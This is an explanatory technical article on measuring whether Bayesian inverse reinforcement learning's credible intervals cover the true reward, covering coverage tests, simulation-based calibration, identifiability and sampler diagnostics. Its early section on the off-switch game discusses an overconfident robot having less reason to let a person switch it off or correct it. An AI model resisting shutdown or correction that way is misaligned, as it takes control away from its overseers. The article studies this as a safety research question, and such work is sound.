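# Testing whether Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning covers the true reward

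## What a coverage test of an inferred reward measures

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. It expresses those goals as a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how good it is. Behaviour rarely determines this function completely, so Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. One can then calculate, for example, that the reward for standing in a certain square lies between 0.2 and 1.1 with probability 90%. A coverage test checks how often such ranges contain the true reward. An experimenter builds a simulated world, sets its reward, runs the inference on a simulated demonstrator's behaviour and checks whether the range contains the reward that was set. Over many worlds, about 90% of these ranges should contain the true reward.

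The result of a coverage test matters because one well-known proposal for keeping AI systems under human control depends on machines that stay rightly unsure of what people want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine should pursue only human preferences, start out uncertain about them, and learn about them from human behaviour. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can put these principles into practice. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple game between a robot and a person, and finds that a robot unsure of what a somewhat rational person wants has a positive incentive to let that person switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*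 (2017) adds that this incentive weakens when the robot is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational. A robot with an overconfident distribution over rewards may therefore be wrong about the goal, and it also has less reason to accept correction.

### A small world with a known reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each state after each action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action.

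A walker moves on a three-by-three grid. The squares are the states, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the walker in place. The reward is 1 for each time step the walker spends in the top right corner and 0 for each time step elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. A walker who starts in that corner and keeps moving into the wall collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

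A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted total from every state. Here, that means taking a shortest route to the corner and staying there. The optimal Q-value, written Q\*(s, a), is the expected discounted total for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. From the middle of the top row, stepping right has a Q-value of 9, because the 10 from the corner is delayed by one step. Stepping up hits the wall and wastes a turn, so its Q-value is 8.1. Stepping left or down has a Q-value of 7.29, because either move takes the walker farther from the corner.

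Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the reward in the corner were 5 instead of 1, the best routes would be the same. If the reward were 0 on every square, every route would be optimal, including the walker's. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward.

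Some methods pick one reward from the set by an extra criterion, such as the largest margin between the demonstrated policy and its alternatives. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) object in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a criterion may exclude the true reward because it lacks a property the method favours. A distribution over rewards can instead assign probability to every candidate.

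### The Bayesian version

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian treatment in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They motivate it with a world of four states in which the demonstrator keeps returning to s1. The preferred action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The demonstrator may return because s1 itself has a high reward, or because s2 or s3 does, since s1 is the way to both.

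Their method needs a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before observing the demonstrator. When no other information is available, they suggest treating each state's reward as an independent draw. A uniform distribution between two limits represents ignorance, a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution suits worlds where most states have negligible rewards, and a beta distribution with peaks at both ends suits planning problems with a few valuable goals.

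The method also needs a demonstrator model, the assumed rule that links a reward to the actions a demonstrator takes. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise total reward, does not take random actions in order to explore, and keeps to one policy throughout. They allow for mistakes, though, and make good actions more likely than bad ones. For a set of demonstrations D, consisting of pairs of states and actions, and a candidate reward r, the likelihood in its now usual form is

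$$p(D \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;\,r)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';\,r)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann likelihood, and a demonstrator who follows it is Boltzmann-rational. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the best action wins. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the mistakes die out. For the walker in the middle of the top row, the formula gives these probabilities:

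| Action | Q-value | Probability at β = 2 | Probability at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9.00 | 81% | 31% |
| Up | 8.10 | 13% | 26% |
| Left | 7.29 | 3% | 22% |
| Down | 7.29 | 3% | 22% |

(Since β multiplies the Q-values, a walker with β = 0.2 and a corner worth 10 would behave exactly like one with β = 2 and a corner worth 1.)

Bayes' rule then combines the prior and the likelihood into the reward posterior, the distribution over rewards after the demonstrations:

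$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\,p(r)}{p(D)}$$

Suppose the learner knows that exactly one of the two top corners has a reward of 1, and considers them equally likely. The walker takes one step to the right from the middle of the top row. At β = 2, that step has a probability of 81% if the reward is in the right corner and just under 3% if it is in the left. After this one step, the posterior probability that the reward is in the right corner is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.03), or about 97%.

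With two candidate rewards, the posterior takes only arithmetic to calculate. When each square has its own unknown reward, it takes much more computation, because the likelihood depends on Q-values that must be computed for every new candidate. Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of rewards that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. At every step, the algorithm proposes a neighbouring reward, computes its optimal Q-values, and then accepts or rejects the proposal. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, saves work by keeping the current optimal policy from one step to the next. While that policy stays optimal, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards. When it stops being optimal, a few update steps are usually enough to correct it.

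That is manageable on a small grid. In tasks where only a neural network can estimate the Q-values, Chan and van der Schaar observe, one round of training can take hours, and the sampler would need thousands of rounds. They replace sampling with an approximation: a neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, and a second network learns a policy alongside it. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the sampling and reverse its direction. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and computes the reward that goes with them:

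$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

For the walker's step to the right, this gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, the correct reward for the middle square, without any planning.

Coverage needs testing in large part because the exact posterior takes so much computation that most practical methods approximate it. An approximation can easily be narrower than the exact posterior.

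### Credible intervals and coverage

A posterior over nine or sixty-four rewards is hard to inspect, so one usually picks a single number, such as the reward of one square, and reports a range for it. A 90% credible interval holds 90% of the posterior probability of that number, and this 90% is called the interval's nominal rate. The usual method, which *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) describes for 95% intervals, is to sort the posterior samples and drop the same number from each end. With 5,000 samples, a 90% interval runs roughly from the 250th smallest to the 4,750th.

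The learner calculates a 90% interval from the prior, the demonstrator model and the samples, without using the true reward, so it produces an interval even if all three are bad. Coverage is the share of repeated trials in which the interval contains the true value, so it depends on the true reward as well as on the calculation. If 90% intervals have only 60% coverage, the learner is overconfident because its intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. Coverage of 99% would mean that the intervals are wider than necessary.

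### The steps of the test

For intervals on the reward, the test runs as follows.

1. Create a world and draw a true reward for it, usually from the same prior that the inference will use.
2. Compute the optimal Q-values for that reward and let a simulated demonstrator choose actions by some rule, for instance the Boltzmann rule with β = 2.
3. Run the inference on the demonstrations. The method may use the layout of the world, but not the true reward.
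4. Compute the 90% credible interval and check whether the true reward lies inside.
5. Repeat with new worlds and new rewards, and divide the number of hits by the number of trials.

In symbols, if trial i has true value $r_i$ and interval $I_i$, the measured coverage over N trials is

$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,r_i \in I_i\,]$$

where the indicator is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Statisticians use a close relative of this procedure to check Bayesian software in general. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, record where the true value ranks among the posterior samples, which is more informative than a plain hit or miss.

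The repetition is essential. A correct 95% interval misses 5% of the time, so with one simulation anything can happen, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) puts it. Talts and colleagues make the point with a toy model in which an unlucky draw of data leaves the true value far out in the tail of the correct posterior. A faulty program that computes a much wider posterior would take in the true value comfortably, and on that one run the faulty program looks like the better one. (There is a separate question of whether the true reward should vary between trials or stay fixed, and the two choices can give different coverage.)

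The precision of a coverage test depends on the number of independent trials. If a method's true coverage is 90%, a test with 100 independent trials has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so results from about 84% to 96% are unsurprising. With 1,000 trials, the standard error falls to roughly 1 point. Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 test used 100 random eight-by-eight gridworlds and checked the interval for the reward in each state. This gives many more than 100 checks, but they aren't all independent, because the squares in each world share the same few demonstrations. Their hits and misses will tend to go together, so 64 squares in one world give less information about coverage than 64 separate worlds would.

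In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir compared their posterior with known rewards. They generated rewards for a world of 16 states, kept those that led the demonstrator to the same trajectory, and plotted the rewards for two of the states beside samples from the posterior. The two sets of points looked very similar. This was a sensible check of the sampler, but judging one world by eye doesn't give a coverage rate to compare with a nominal 90%.

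The whole test needs simulation because step 4 requires the true reward, which nobody can observe directly in a person. One can ask people what they want or check whether the posterior predicts their next action, but their answers and actions are just more behaviour that many different rewards would explain. This difficulty is general. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) write in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* that, outside simple special cases, only simulation gives access to the true amount of uncertainty. The drawback is that the demonstrator in the test is a program, which makes only the mistakes the experimenter wrote into it.

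Good coverage alone also doesn't show that a method has learned from the demonstrations. As Bürkner and colleagues point out, a method that ignores the demonstrations and always returns the prior will pass a coverage test if the experimenter draws the true rewards from that prior. A comparison of methods therefore has to include the width of their intervals. Among methods with correct coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals has learned the most.

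The meaning of a failure depends on steps 1 and 2. In a matched test, the experimenter draws the reward from the learner's own prior and has the demonstrator follow the learner's own model, so a coverage shortfall too large to be chance points to an error in the computation. Talts and colleagues state that such a check cannot show whether the model is adequate. To test adequacy, the experimenter has to introduce misspecification, a difference between what the learner assumes and what produced the data. The three-by-three grid gives an idea of the size of the effect. A learner who assumes β = 2 is 97% sure of the right-hand corner after one step to the right, but if the walker's β is really 0.2, that step justifies a probability of only 58%.

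## What Bayes' rule guarantees when the model is right

If the true rewards are drawn from the learner's prior and the demonstrations from its likelihood, exact 90% credible intervals contain the true reward in 90% of trials. This holds for every world, prior and demonstrator model.

### Why the hits add up to 90%

Suppose the reward is in one of the two top corners, chosen at random, and the walker takes one step from the middle of the top row with β = 2. Out of 1,000 such worlds, about 500 have the reward on the right, and the walker steps right in about 406 of these. It also steps right in about 13 of the 500 worlds with the reward on the left. So the learner sees a step to the right in about 419 worlds, and each time it gives the right-hand corner a probability of 97%. The reward is there in 406 of the 419 worlds, which is 97%. The two percentages must agree because Bayes' rule computes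 this ratio.

For the general case, let I(D) be the 90% credible interval that the learner reports after seeing demonstrations D. Draw r from the prior and D from the likelihood. The probability of a hit is

$$P(r \in I(D)) = \sum_D \int_{I(D)} p(D \mid r)\,p(r)\,dr = \sum_D p(D) \int_{I(D)} p(r \mid D)\,dr = \sum_D p(D) \times 0.9 = 0.9$$

The first expression adds up the probabilities of all the ways to get a hit. Bayes' rule turns it into the second, since p(D | r) p(r) equals p(D) p(r | D). The inner integral is 0.9 for every D, by the definition of a 90% credible interval, and the probabilities of all possible demonstrations sum to 1. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues, 2004) gives the same proof for counting experiments in particle physics.

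The proof applies whether the interval cuts off equal tails or is as short as possible, and whether it concerns one square's reward, the difference in reward between two squares or the regret of a policy. If the posterior puts positive probability on individual values, as with the two corners, there may be no set that holds exactly 90% of it. The learner then has to report a larger set, so coverage is at least 90%.

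The proof also doesn't depend on how people actually behave. Suppose the experimenter replaces the Boltzmann rule with one under which the demonstrator prefers the worst action. As long as the learner assumes the same rule, its intervals still have 90% coverage. A matched test therefore checks only the computation and gives no evidence that people are Boltzmann-rational or that their rewards resemble draws from the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, advise combining such tests with checks against real data.

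A strictly matched test is harder to build than it looks, because the learner's assumptions must account for everything it is given, including the map. The 2026 gridworld test by Bajgar and colleagues is close to matched. They drew the rewards from the learner's prior and gave the learner the right β. But they also made episodes end at the best 10% of squares in each world and at a random tenth of all squares, so about half of these terminal squares are among the best in their world. The learner is told which squares are terminal, but its prior treats them like any others. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to this test, even for a perfect sampler.

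### Average coverage and coverage at one reward

The guarantee holds on average over true rewards drawn from the prior, so coverage for any single true reward can be much higher or much lower. In a simple example, the learner estimates one unknown number with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It sees one observation y, the true value plus normal noise of standard deviation 1. Its posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so the 90% interval is y/2 ± 1.16.

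Now fix the true value at 3. The observation is then typically around 3, which puts the centre of the interval around 1.5 and its upper end around 2.7. The interval reaches 3 only if y is at least 3.67, and that happens in 25% of trials. For a general true value μ, the coverage is

$$C(\mu) = \Phi(\mu + 2.33) - \Phi(\mu - 2.33)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first column of results below comes from this formula, and the other two come from the same calculation with more observations.

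| True value | Coverage, 1 observation | Coverage, 10 observations | Coverage, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| 1 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 63% | 85% | 89% |
| 3 | 25% | 78% | 89% |

Averaged over the prior, every column gives exactly 90%. True values near 0 are common and get too much coverage, while values beyond 2 in either direction make up only 5% of draws and get too little. (Talts and colleagues use the same model for their unlucky draw, y = 2.1 with a true value of 0, but Talts and colleagues print the posterior's standard deviation as 0.5 when it is the variance that equals 0.5. With the right figure, the 90% interval runs from −0.11 to 2.21 and still contains 0. Their argument needs a slightly unluckier draw, above 2.33.)

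Coverage is 90% in every group when we sort the trials by what the learner saw, even among trials with an extreme observation such as y = 4. If we instead sort them by the true value, which the learner didn't see, coverage varies across groups, as in the table.

Statisticians have long known about this gap. *Optimal properties of some Bayesian inferences* (2007) notes that credible regions generally lack their stated coverage at each fixed parameter value and can do rather poorly by that standard. Heinrich and colleagues warn that in some problems a 95% credible interval has zero coverage for certain true values. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, also distinguish coverage averaged over the prior from coverage at a fixed value.

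If the model is right, more data usually closes the gap between fixed-value coverage and the nominal rate. According to *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010), this gap is of order 1/√n for most priors, where n is the number of observations.

In inverse reinforcement learning, more demonstrations can correct only some errors in the prior, because some features of a reward never affect behaviour. On the three-by-three grid, adding 1 to every square's reward raises every Q-value by 10, and the demonstrator acts exactly as before. No number of demonstrations will therefore correct a prior that is wrong about the overall level of reward.

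### What this means for hand-designed gridworlds

Researchers often illustrate a method on a small world they design by hand. In their 2024 paper on ValueWalk, Bajgar and colleagues used a three-by-three grid with a reward of 10 in the top right corner and a hazard with a reward of −30 beside it. Their prior for each square was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the hazard lies three standard deviations from the prior mean. Only about one in forty grids drawn from that prior would contain a reward this extreme.

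The theorem guarantees nothing about a single world like this, and whether a program's result covers the −30 is as weak a test of the program as any other single run. The world is still useful for comparing algorithms. Bajgar and colleagues ran both ValueWalk and the older PolicyWalk on it, and a statistical test found no significant difference between their samples for any of the nine rewards.

Pooling the squares of a hand-designed world can hide a serious failure. Suppose eight squares have a true reward of 0, a ninth is a hazard at −3, and the learner gets one noisy measurement of each, as in the example above. The expected share of intervals that contain the true reward is (8 × 98% + 25%) / 9, or 90%. The intervals look calibrated overall, but the hazard's interval misses its true reward three times out of four, almost always by making the hazard look milder than it is.

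Someone who cares mainly about rare hazards may well want to know the coverage at exactly that reward. They can reasonably measure it by keeping the reward fixed and generating new demonstrations many times. The right benchmark for each square is the coverage an exact sampler achieves there at the same reward, not 90%.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration, the ranking method of Talts and colleagues, can also indicate what has gone wrong. Applied to rewards, it works as follows.

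1. Draw a true reward from the prior and simulate a demonstrator who follows the assumed model.
2. Run the inference and take L independent draws from the posterior it returns.
3. Choose one number, such as the reward of a certain square, and count how many of the L draws lie below the true value. This count is the rank of the truth, and it runs from 0 to L.
4. Repeat with many worlds and plot a histogram of the ranks.

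If the computation is correct, the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Given the demonstrations, the true reward and the L draws all come from the same distribution, so the truth is equally likely to have any of the L + 1 possible ranks. With 99 draws, each of the 100 ranks has a probability of 1%. The interval from the 5th smallest draw to the 95th smallest contains the truth when the rank is between 5 and 94, which is 90 of the 100 ranks. A flat histogram therefore means correct coverage at 90%, 50% and every other level.

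The shape of an uneven histogram shows how the posterior is wrong. If the posterior is too narrow, or overconfident, the truth often lies below or above nearly all the draws, so the ranks pile up at both ends in a U shape. If it is too wide, the truth usually lies in the middle of the draws and the histogram has a hump. A slope indicates bias. For example, if the draws are too low on average, the truth ranks high too often. The histogram distinguishes a narrow posterior from a biased one, whereas a coverage rate of 80% could come from either.

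Talts and colleagues deliberately produced a U shape by fitting a regression with a prior of standard deviation 1 when the true values came from one of standard deviation 10. *Validating Uncertainty Propagation Approaches for Two-Stage Bayesian Spatial Models Using Simulation-Based Calibration* (Villejo, Martino and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a common shortcut in spatial statistics. One model estimates a map, for instance of humidity, and a second model relates humidity to disease as if that estimate were exact. The test showed that the shortcut understates the uncertainty in the second model. Chan and van der Schaar's variational method takes a similar shortcut by tying the reward posterior to a single estimate of the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues argue that this makes the posterior much too narrow, and their gridworld test supports this.

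The number of worlds limits how many bars the histogram can have. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 trials per bar. With 1,000 worlds, that allows 50 bars, and chance alone can put a bar's count anywhere between about 10 and 32. With the 100 worlds of a typical gridworld test, it allows only five bars, which can show a strong U shape but little more.

Ranking one reward at a time misses two kinds of fault. The first is that a method can ignore the demonstrations and return the prior, which passes this test just as it passes a coverage test. To catch this, Modrák and colleagues propose ranking a quantity that depends on the data, and they find the likelihood especially useful. Here, one would calculate how probable the demonstrations are under the true reward and under each posterior draw. If the draws come from the prior, the demonstrations are less probable under most of them than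 under the true reward, so the true reward ranks near the top far too often. In their example, with three observations of a pair of unknown numbers, this exposed the fault after a handful of simulations.

Checking coverage one reward at a time also misses correlations between rewards. Modrák and colleagues built a posterior that was right for each of two numbers separately but treated them as independent. It passed when they ranked each number, but failed when they ranked the sum, the difference or the likelihood. This matters for gridworlds because the demonstrator's choices depend on how the squares' rewards compare. In the 2024 grid, the goal's reward could be negative only if other squares' rewards were negative too, and an approximation that ignores this dependence could still have perfect coverage on every square.

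A failed test doesn't show whether the fault is in the simulator, the model's code or the sampling algorithm, and it doesn't correct the fault. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) aims to go beyond testing and obtain roughly calibrated intervals.

### The error of the count

A measured coverage rate is a proportion, so it has the standard error of a proportion. If the true coverage is p and there are N independent trials, the standard error is

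$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measures how often 95% bounds hold across 200 random nine-by-nine worlds. For a correct 95% bound, the standard error of this rate is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. A correct bound could easily hold in anywhere from 92% to 98% of the worlds, so a rate of 93% is not enough to conclude that a bound is too low. Halving the standard error would take 800 worlds.

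The range of acceptable coverage rates has to be wider when there are many comparisons. *A Bayesian accelerated failure time model for interval censored three-state screening outcomes* (2021), a study of a model for medical screening, measured the coverage of 95% intervals over 500 simulated data sets. A single rate would look suspicious below about 93%, but the study set the limit at 90.8% because it checked many parameters under many conditions. Testing the 64 squares of a gridworld separately requires a similar adjustment, because even if every square is correct, about three will look faulty by chance at the usual 5% level.

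The formula also assumes independent trials, but the squares in one world share the same demonstrations and the same run of the algorithm. If hits on m squares in the same world have an average correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 100 worlds of 64 squares and a coverage of 90%, the standard error is 0.4 points if the squares are independent and 1 point if ρ is 0.1. If all the squares in a world hit or miss together, it is 3 points, the same as for 100 independent trials.

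One can avoid guessing ρ by computing the share of hits in each world and taking the standard error from the spread of those shares across worlds. Bajgar and colleagues report their 2026 results this way. The standard error for their own method was 0.4 points, about what 6,400 independent checks would give. So the dependence made little difference in that test, probably because each world had at most 25 demonstrated steps, which left many squares close to their independent priors. The dependence could be much stronger with longer demonstrations, or with rewards built from a few shared features.

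### Sampling chains that imitate miscalibration

The guarantee applies to the exact posterior, which a Markov chain only approximates. Each step of the chain starts from the previous one, so neighbouring draws resemble each other, and a thousand of them may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent draws. Statisticians call this smaller number the effective sample size.

A small effective sample makes a correct posterior look overconfident. If the chain provides the equivalent of five independent draws, the truth is equally likely to fall in any of six positions among them, including below every draw and above every draw. Even an interval that spans all the draws therefore covers the truth only 67% of the time. The clustered draws also produce spikes at both ends of the rank histogram, much like the U shape of a posterior that is too narrow.

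Talts and colleagues recommend thinning the chain, which means keeping only every tenth or hundredth draw, depending on the effective sample size. If too few draws remain, they recommend running the chain longer. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes chains of 100 warm-up steps and 200 draws, generally thinned to 50. If the spikes persist after proper thinning, the chain is probably not exploring the whole posterior.

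That second problem is more serious, and inverse reinforcement learning is prone to it because quite different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state world, the demonstrator may value s1 itself or the states it leads to. A chain that finds one explanation and never reaches the other will return a narrow posterior that omits the second. A common safeguard is to run several chains and compute R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains agree. Bajgar and colleagues obtained values of at most 1.01 for every reward in their 2024 grid. But chains that all get stuck on the same explanation also agree, so an R-hat close to 1 is necessary but not sufficient to show that the chains have explored the whole posterior.

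Researchers may be tempted to run short chains because long ones are slow. On a twelve-by-twelve grid, Bajgar and colleagues measured 246 seconds per effective draw for PolicyWalk and 0.77 seconds for ValueWalk. At those rates, a test with 1,000 worlds and 100 effective draws in each would take about 285 days on one machine with PolicyWalk and about 21 hours with ValueWalk.

A wrong demonstrator model and chains that are too short can both lower coverage, and they are easiest to confuse when the experimenter deliberately uses a demonstrator who breaks the learner's assumptions. Running a test first with a demonstrator who satisfies those assumptions, using the same worlds and chain length, can tell the two causes apart. If coverage is already low in that test, the sampler is the cause.

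## Which quantity the interval should cover

The coverage guarantee holds for any quantity that the reward determines, even one that cannot be inferred from the demonstrations. How much a user learns from a coverage rate therefore depends on which quantity the experimenter chooses.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Potential shaping changes a reward without changing a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behaviour. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

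$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of the added terms is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each later potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Every path from s₀ loses the same amount, whatever the demonstrator does on the way, so the new Q-value is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action a. In the Boltzmann formula, the factor e^(−βΦ(s)) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels.

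Suppose the middle square in the top row of the three-by-three grid has a potential of 5 and every other square has a potential of 0. Leaving that square now subtracts 5 from the reward, entering it adds 4.5, and bumping into the wall there subtracts 0.5. That square's four Q-values fall from 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 7.29 to 4, 3.1, 2.29 and 2.29. At β = 2, the walker still steps right from there 81% of the time.

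Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that when β is known, only one other kind of change to the reward leaves a Boltzmann-rational policy the same. It moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the unknowns for a similar demonstrator that also values randomness in its own choices. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards, and the policy fixes n × (k − 1) numbers, which leaves n unknown. On the grid, 9 of 36 numbers are unknown, one per square.

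Much less of the reward is left undetermined if it depends only on the square, since most shaping would make it depend on the action too. For deterministic worlds, Cao and colleagues show that only a constant added to every state's reward stays unknown, provided a chain of links connects all states. Two states are linked if the demonstrator can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The grid meets this condition because the walker can bump into walls and stay put. If it couldn't stay put, and the squares were colored like a chessboard, every step would take it to a square of the other color. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from that of every white one would then leave the walker's behavior unchanged.

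Demonstrations also leave the scale of the reward open. Multiplying the reward by a positive number c multiplies every discounted total by c, and therefore every optimal Q-value. It follows that

$$\beta\,Q^*(s,a;\,r) = Q^*(s,a;\,\beta r)$$

so the likelihood depends on β and r only through their product. The data cannot distinguish a careful demonstrator with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake. A learner with priors on both β and the scale learns their product, and only the priors determine how the posterior divides it. A learner who fixes β in advance has assumed the scale.

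*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data, a learner that assumes the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, and that the Boltzmann model has this guarantee for no other kind of error. If the learner assumes β = 2 and the truth is 0.2, it infers reward differences at a tenth of their true size. Narrow intervals for those differences would miss the true values, but the learner could still pick the better of any two policies.

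### Coverage without learning

Call the part of the reward that affects behaviour θ and the silent part η. The likelihood depends only on θ, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\eta \mid \theta, D) = p(\eta \mid \theta)$$

Given θ, the posterior for η is the same as the prior, however many demonstrations there are. In a matched test, the experimenter draws η from that prior, so an interval for η has the right coverage as long as the program reproduces the prior correctly.

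Suppose the nine squares of the grid have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and no square ends the episode. The average of the nine rewards then has a prior standard deviation of 10/√9, or 3.3, and demonstrations never change it. With unlimited demonstrations and a known β, the learner finds out every difference between squares, but the interval for any one square still extends 5.5 in each direction. All nine intervals hit or miss together, because their only remaining error is the shared error in the average. If the experimenter designs the world by hand and its average reward happens to be 10, all nine intervals miss. (Terminal squares can remove this ambiguity, since their potential has to be 0.)

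A matched coverage test can't detect a posterior that ignores the data and returns the prior, so it can mislead someone tuning a method. Chan and van der Schaar's method has a parameter λ that controls how tightly it ties the rewards to the Q-values. On a three-by-three grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that λ = 0.1 essentially returned the prior, while λ = 0.5 shrank the standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of the nine squares. Anyone who tuned λ for 90% coverage could easily choose λ = 0.1. Bajgar and colleagues instead chose the λ that brought the method closest to the exact posterior on separate worlds.

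An error that ignores part of the data is harder to notice. Modrák and colleagues prove that a posterior which is exact for some of the data passes every check that doesn't involve the rest of the data. A program that drops the last step of each demonstration could therefore have perfect coverage. Ranking the likelihood can expose such an error, but the power of this check depends on how much data the posterior ignores. In their experiments, detecting the error took about 20 simulations when the posterior ignored one of three observations. When it ignored one of twenty, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations.

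Sorting the trials by what the learner saw is another way to catch a posterior that ignores the data. When Modrák and colleagues split their trials by the average of the observations, the ranks were uniform overall but far from uniform within each half. In a gridworld, one could compute coverage separately for the squares where the demonstrator spent the most time. Exact 90% posterior intervals also have 90% coverage on those squares, but intervals from the prior generally don't, because the rewards there tend to be above the prior mean.

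### Measures of sharpness

Sharpness is how concentrated a posterior is. The simplest measure is the interval's width, compared with the prior's width to show how much the demonstrations narrowed it.

A second measure is the log density that the posterior gives to the true reward. (Log loss is the same number with its sign reversed.) It penalises a posterior for being too wide and for being in the wrong place, and in a matched test the exact posterior has the best possible average. In the 2026 gridworld test, Bajgar and colleagues report −2.432 for ValueWalk and −2.437 for QVIRL, their faster approximate method. These figures are evidently averages per square. The prior was normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and returning it unchanged would score

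$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \times 3^2) \approx -2.52$$

So the demonstrations improved the score by less than 0.09. If they had narrowed every square's distribution equally, the intervals would be only about 8% narrower than the prior's. The demonstrators never visited most of the squares, so measuring coverage over all 64 largely checks whether the program reproduces the prior.

The third measure is the distance to the exact posterior, which requires a reliable sampler and therefore a small world. Posteriors can differ in ways that coverage and log density don't measure. ValueWalk and QVIRL, for example, have almost the same log density, and both have coverage close to 90%, but their reward distributions are 0.49 apart in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The action probabilities they predict differ by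 0.21 in total variation, so about a fifth of the probability is on different actions.

### The targets compared on one decision

Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, demonstrations can determine a quantity only if all rewards that produce the same data give it the same value. A single choice between two actions is enough to show whether the usual targets pass this test.

The demonstrator goes left or right, receives the reward for that action, and the episode ends. The true rewards are 0.5 for left and 2.5 for right. The learner's prior for each is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it knows that β = 2. The demonstrator should go right 98.2% of the time, and in 100 choices it goes right 98 times. Numerical integration gives these intervals:

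| Quantity | True value | 90% interval | Contains the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for left | 0.5 | −2.16 to 0.23 | No |
| Reward for right | 2.5 | −0.23 to 2.16 | No |
| Normalised weight of left | 0.17 | −0.94 to 0.10 | No |
| Normalised weight of right | 0.83 | −0.10 to 0.94 | Yes |
| Reward for right minus reward for left | 2.0 | 1.43 to 2.55 | Yes |
| Probability of going right | 98.2% | 94.5% to 99.4% | Yes |
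| Regret of always going right | 0 | 0 to 0 | Yes |

The learner's estimates of both rewards are wrong, yet it assigns a probability of less than one in a billion to left being better. The average of the two rewards is 1.5, about two standard deviations from the prior mean. The demonstrator's choices depend only on the difference between the rewards, so no number of choices would correct the learner's estimate of the average. More data would narrow the interval for the difference, but the interval for each reward would still extend about 1.16 on either side of its center.

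Intervals for individual rewards are useful for checking a sampler and how it handles the prior, but they are a poor guide for choosing an action. Setting one state's reward to 0 removes the unknown level, but every other interval then describes a difference from that state's reward.

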